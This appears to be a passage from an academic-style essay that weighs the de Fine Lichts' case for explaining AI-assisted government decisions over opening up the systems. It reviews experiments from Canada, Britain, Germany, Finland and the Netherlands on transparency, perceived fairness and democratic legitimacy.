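The de Fine Lichts expect full transparency to overload the public with information and bury the relevant facts, rather than help people understand decisions. A Canadian case partly supports them. Canada's immigration department uses a system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk, and the government has published an impact assessment and a peer review of it. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. Applicants still relied on one another's experiences to work out how decisions were made. Because the documents described the system in general, the case shows that disclosure can leave people uninformed, but not that reasons for individual decisions would have satisfied them.

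The third argument is about control. If citizens can inspect the system, they may feel more able to hold officials to account. The de Fine Lichts reply that people may suspect the government of hiding the "real code" or a back door, and that those who cannot understand the code may feel less in control than before.

Secrecy can also make people feel powerless. For *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had 1,198 people in Britain read about tax, welfare and bail decisions and rate their sense of losing control from 1 to 7. The average was 4.14 when humans did the work. It was 5.43 when the text described the benefits of AI but warned that its workings were opaque, and 5.36 when it warned that people might be unable to contest its decisions. Trust in government fell after both warnings. Nobody received either the code or an explanation, so the experiment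 cannot show which would help more. The response to the second warning suggests that people care about being able to challenge a decision, which is part of what the de Fine Lichts recommend.

Finally, people may consider openness fair in itself, even if they cannot understand what they see. On this point, the de Fine Lichts cite experimental evidence that transparency does not reliably increase trust or acceptance, from Jenny de Fine Licht's study of the library and traffic decisions and Grimmelikhuijsen's dissertation. Like de Fine Licht and Naurin before them, they also warn of disappointment.

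### Reasons and someone to answer for them

The de Fine Lichts illustrate their proposal with the example of a bank clerk who uses AI to assess a loan application. The system explains that a loan of this size requires a certain amount of collateral, because a certain percentage of borrowers with less collateral have defaulted. The customer has slightly too little. If she thinks the refusal is unfair, she can put her case to the clerk, who starts an appeal.

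They argue that such short explanations can achieve most of what people want from full transparency. Citizens can find the relevant facts, know whom to blame, and react when something looks wrong, without having to monitor the government all the time. Officials who know they will have to justify a decision have a reason to think it through first, and they can still speak freely because the meeting is closed. An explanation also shows respect, which may help people who lose out accept the result.

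The restriction applies only to the general public. The de Fine Lichts favour access for auditors, researchers and others who can decipher algorithms, and think this could improve decisions and raise perceived legitimacy. Decision-makers may also need to see how the algorithms work.

### How much of this rests on the earlier experiments

Jenny de Fine Licht's experiments directly support only the reply about fairness. The case for closed meetings comes mainly from political theory and research on deliberation. The claim that explanations convey respect comes from research on procedural justice. The de Fine Lichts list the school experiment in their references, and its result on giving reasons after a closed meeting fits their conclusion, but they do not base their argument on it. They acknowledge that their analysis depends on "a considerable number of assumptions and guesses".

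The school experiment is also a problem for their argument, because students rated visible deliberation as fairer than reasons alone. To prefer reasons, the de Fine Lichts need to assume that the public would usually see something less attractive than that deliberation. This is plausible for source code, which does not show anyone listening to an opponent or conceding a point. It is less obvious for the first phase. Politicians who debate whether to renovate the most neglected schools or the ones that are cheapest to renovate are doing much what the school conference did, and residents might think better of them for it. The de Fine Lichts would answer that an audience makes such debates worse.

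Some participants in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) also wanted to see more than a conclusion. They took part in collective decisions supported by AI. In one version they could see how people had voted, and they gave this as their main reason for finding the process legitimate. Several said that majority support was no explanation at all for why a proposal had passed. But they had voted themselves, and people who only receive a decision may be less interested in how others voted.

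The de Fine Lichts give policy area little role in their AI framework, although they cite the experiment which found that the effect of transparency depends on it. They recommend explanations as a general default. If the renovation system has to weigh fire safety against cost, a candid explanation of the weights would expose a taboo trade-off, as it could for the traffic barriers. The de Fine Lichts recognise that designing AI involves morally controversial trade-offs, but their remedy is to give the people who make them privacy, which candid explanations would partly undo.

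### Experiments on automated decisions

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested whether giving reasons makes automated decisions seem fairer. They recruited 4,250 people in Germany, roughly representative in age, gender and education. Each participant read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother seeking a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's programme. Some participants read that a human official made the decisions, and others read that a fully automated system did.

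The researchers also varied the reasons at random. In the daycare case, a control group read only that the authority could not offer the mother a place. A second group also read that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations", with no details about her case. A third read the general criteria, such as the capacity of the centres she had chosen. Two further groups read the criteria and a sentence about her own application. One read that her chosen centres had no places left, and the other read that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

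Participants rated how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table gives the increase over the control group in points, adjusted for the scenario and participants' backgrounds.

| Reason given | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
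| Criteria and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Criteria and the cause of the result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

When given no reasons, participants rated automated decisions about 0.6 points less fair than human ones. With either kind of individual explanation, the gap shrank to about 0.2. This supports the de Fine Lichts' advice to explain AI decisions in terms of the person's own case. It does not show that explaining decisions works better than opening the system, because no version disclosed the system's workings. Participants also did not say whether they would go along with the decision. The cases had fairly clear rules and causes, but decisions made by a complex machine-learning system may not have such a neat explanation.

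Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) more directly compared explaining an algorithm with making it accessible. His two cases were a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanation had a stronger effect on trust than access did, and some of the benefit extended to trust in the human decision-maker. But the effects were not robust across the two cases, which is another reason to doubt that one default suits every decision.

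A replication in China, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, weakens the case against access. FORRT's database of replications records a mixed result in its entry on Grimmelikhuijsen's study, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Fang and colleagues confirmed that explanations increase trust, but found that access to the algorithm also mattered. People may therefore want both, even if explanations do more.

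Openness also helped in Finnish experiments on child protection, a field where one might expect people to find an algorithm's workings disturbing. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) surveyed 842 senior public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens, varying whether the algorithm was transparent and how much discretion humans kept. Both transparency and human discretion raised perceived legitimacy, with larger effects among administrators. The larger effects among administrators are surprising because *AI in the Public Eye*, the conference paper on the citizen survey, had predicted that the public would value disclosure more than civil servants did. The benefit of transparency does not contradict the taboo explanation, since people can learn about an algorithm without reading that it weighs a child's safety against money.

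Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, found smaller benefits from explaining how a system works in general. They presented six systems, in areas ranging from health and public services to online shopping, to national samples in France, Germany and Italy. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to delegate decisions to the systems, mostly by improving their attitudes to them, but concerns about privacy persisted. The explanations covered the systems rather than a decision about a particular person, which may be partly why they had less effect than the individual reasons in the German experiment.

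### Empty reasons and contested ones

In the German experiment, even the reference to "applicable regulations" made decisions seem fairer. When a human decided on the university application, the reference worked about as well as an individual explanation. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), which reports two experiments, suggests a possible reason: people may trust an algorithm's recommendations more when they see the government making an effort to explain them, whatever the explanation says.

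This helps a public body that wants acceptance, but it also makes it more tempting to give reasons that only look good. The de Fine Lichts advise decision-makers to give "favorable reasons" for an AI system's goals, and they acknowledge that such reasons may not be genuine. They respond with Naurin's research on lobbyists in the European Union, who have to present serious arguments even behind closed doors. Public and private behaviour may therefore differ less than people imagine. This is some reassurance about the quality of the arguments, but a respectable argument may still not be the one that settled the matter.

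People may also be harder to satisfy when the decision is about them. Das and colleagues report that Canadian immigration lawyers complained about standard refusal letters that seemed "very generic" and unconnected to the evidence applicants had sent in.

An explanation of an AI system's decision can be false even if everyone involved is honest. De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022) point out in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* that a cause that plausibly explains a system's output may not be the one that produced it, and that only regular audits can check this. The public cannot tell from an explanation whether it is true, so the access for auditors that the de Fine Lichts mention briefly is essential to their proposal.

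De Bruijn and colleagues also doubt that even good explanations will make people accept a decision that has serious consequences and is politically contested. One of their cases is a Dutch system that combined government databases to detect fraud and marked entire neighbourhoods as suspicious. Officials could explain up to a point how it selected people, but the public still objected. The researchers chose their three cases to illustrate failure, and did not test whether people would have objected more without an explanation. In the Dutch regulator experiment, giving reasons seemed to help most with the sanction that participants liked least. De Bruijn and colleagues still agree with the de Fine Lichts that officials should explain their decisions rather than the AI. A judge who has to justify a sentence can't just point to a risk score, and so has a reason to question it. But de Bruijn and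 colleagues would also explain how the algorithm was developed and involve the public in designing it, which requires more transparency in process than the de Fine Lichts recommend.

Explaining single decisions can leave larger problems hidden. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, gives the example of someone who learns why an algorithm denied them a benefit, but not that the data were biased or that a private company shaped the system. The de Fine Lichts could reply that officials should also give reasons for the goals and the coding. Those reasons would reveal such problems only if officials knew about them and chose to mention them.

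Other critics dispute whether acceptance is the right aim. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats opacity as a defect in legitimacy itself, drawing on an argument by Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari. They hold that an authority's decisions are democratically legitimate only if they serve the aims of elected lawmakers and rest on reasons that the people affected can access. The reasons must also concern the individual case, so the police may fine a driver for speeding but not for owning the kind of sports car that speeding drivers tend to own.

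This exposes a weakness in the de Fine Lichts' loan example, though it does not directly refute their argument, because they set out to explain perceived legitimacy. In the example, the customer learns what happened to other people with too little collateral. She may well accept this clear explanation, but it is a statistic about a group. A welfare office that gave the same kind of reason would not meet the standard that Beckman and his co-authors set.

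They accept that a public authority may use machine learning if the decision to introduce the system is itself public and reasoned, and if appeals do not go to another automated system. The customer in the loan example can appeal through a clerk, which meets the second condition if a person then reconsiders her case.
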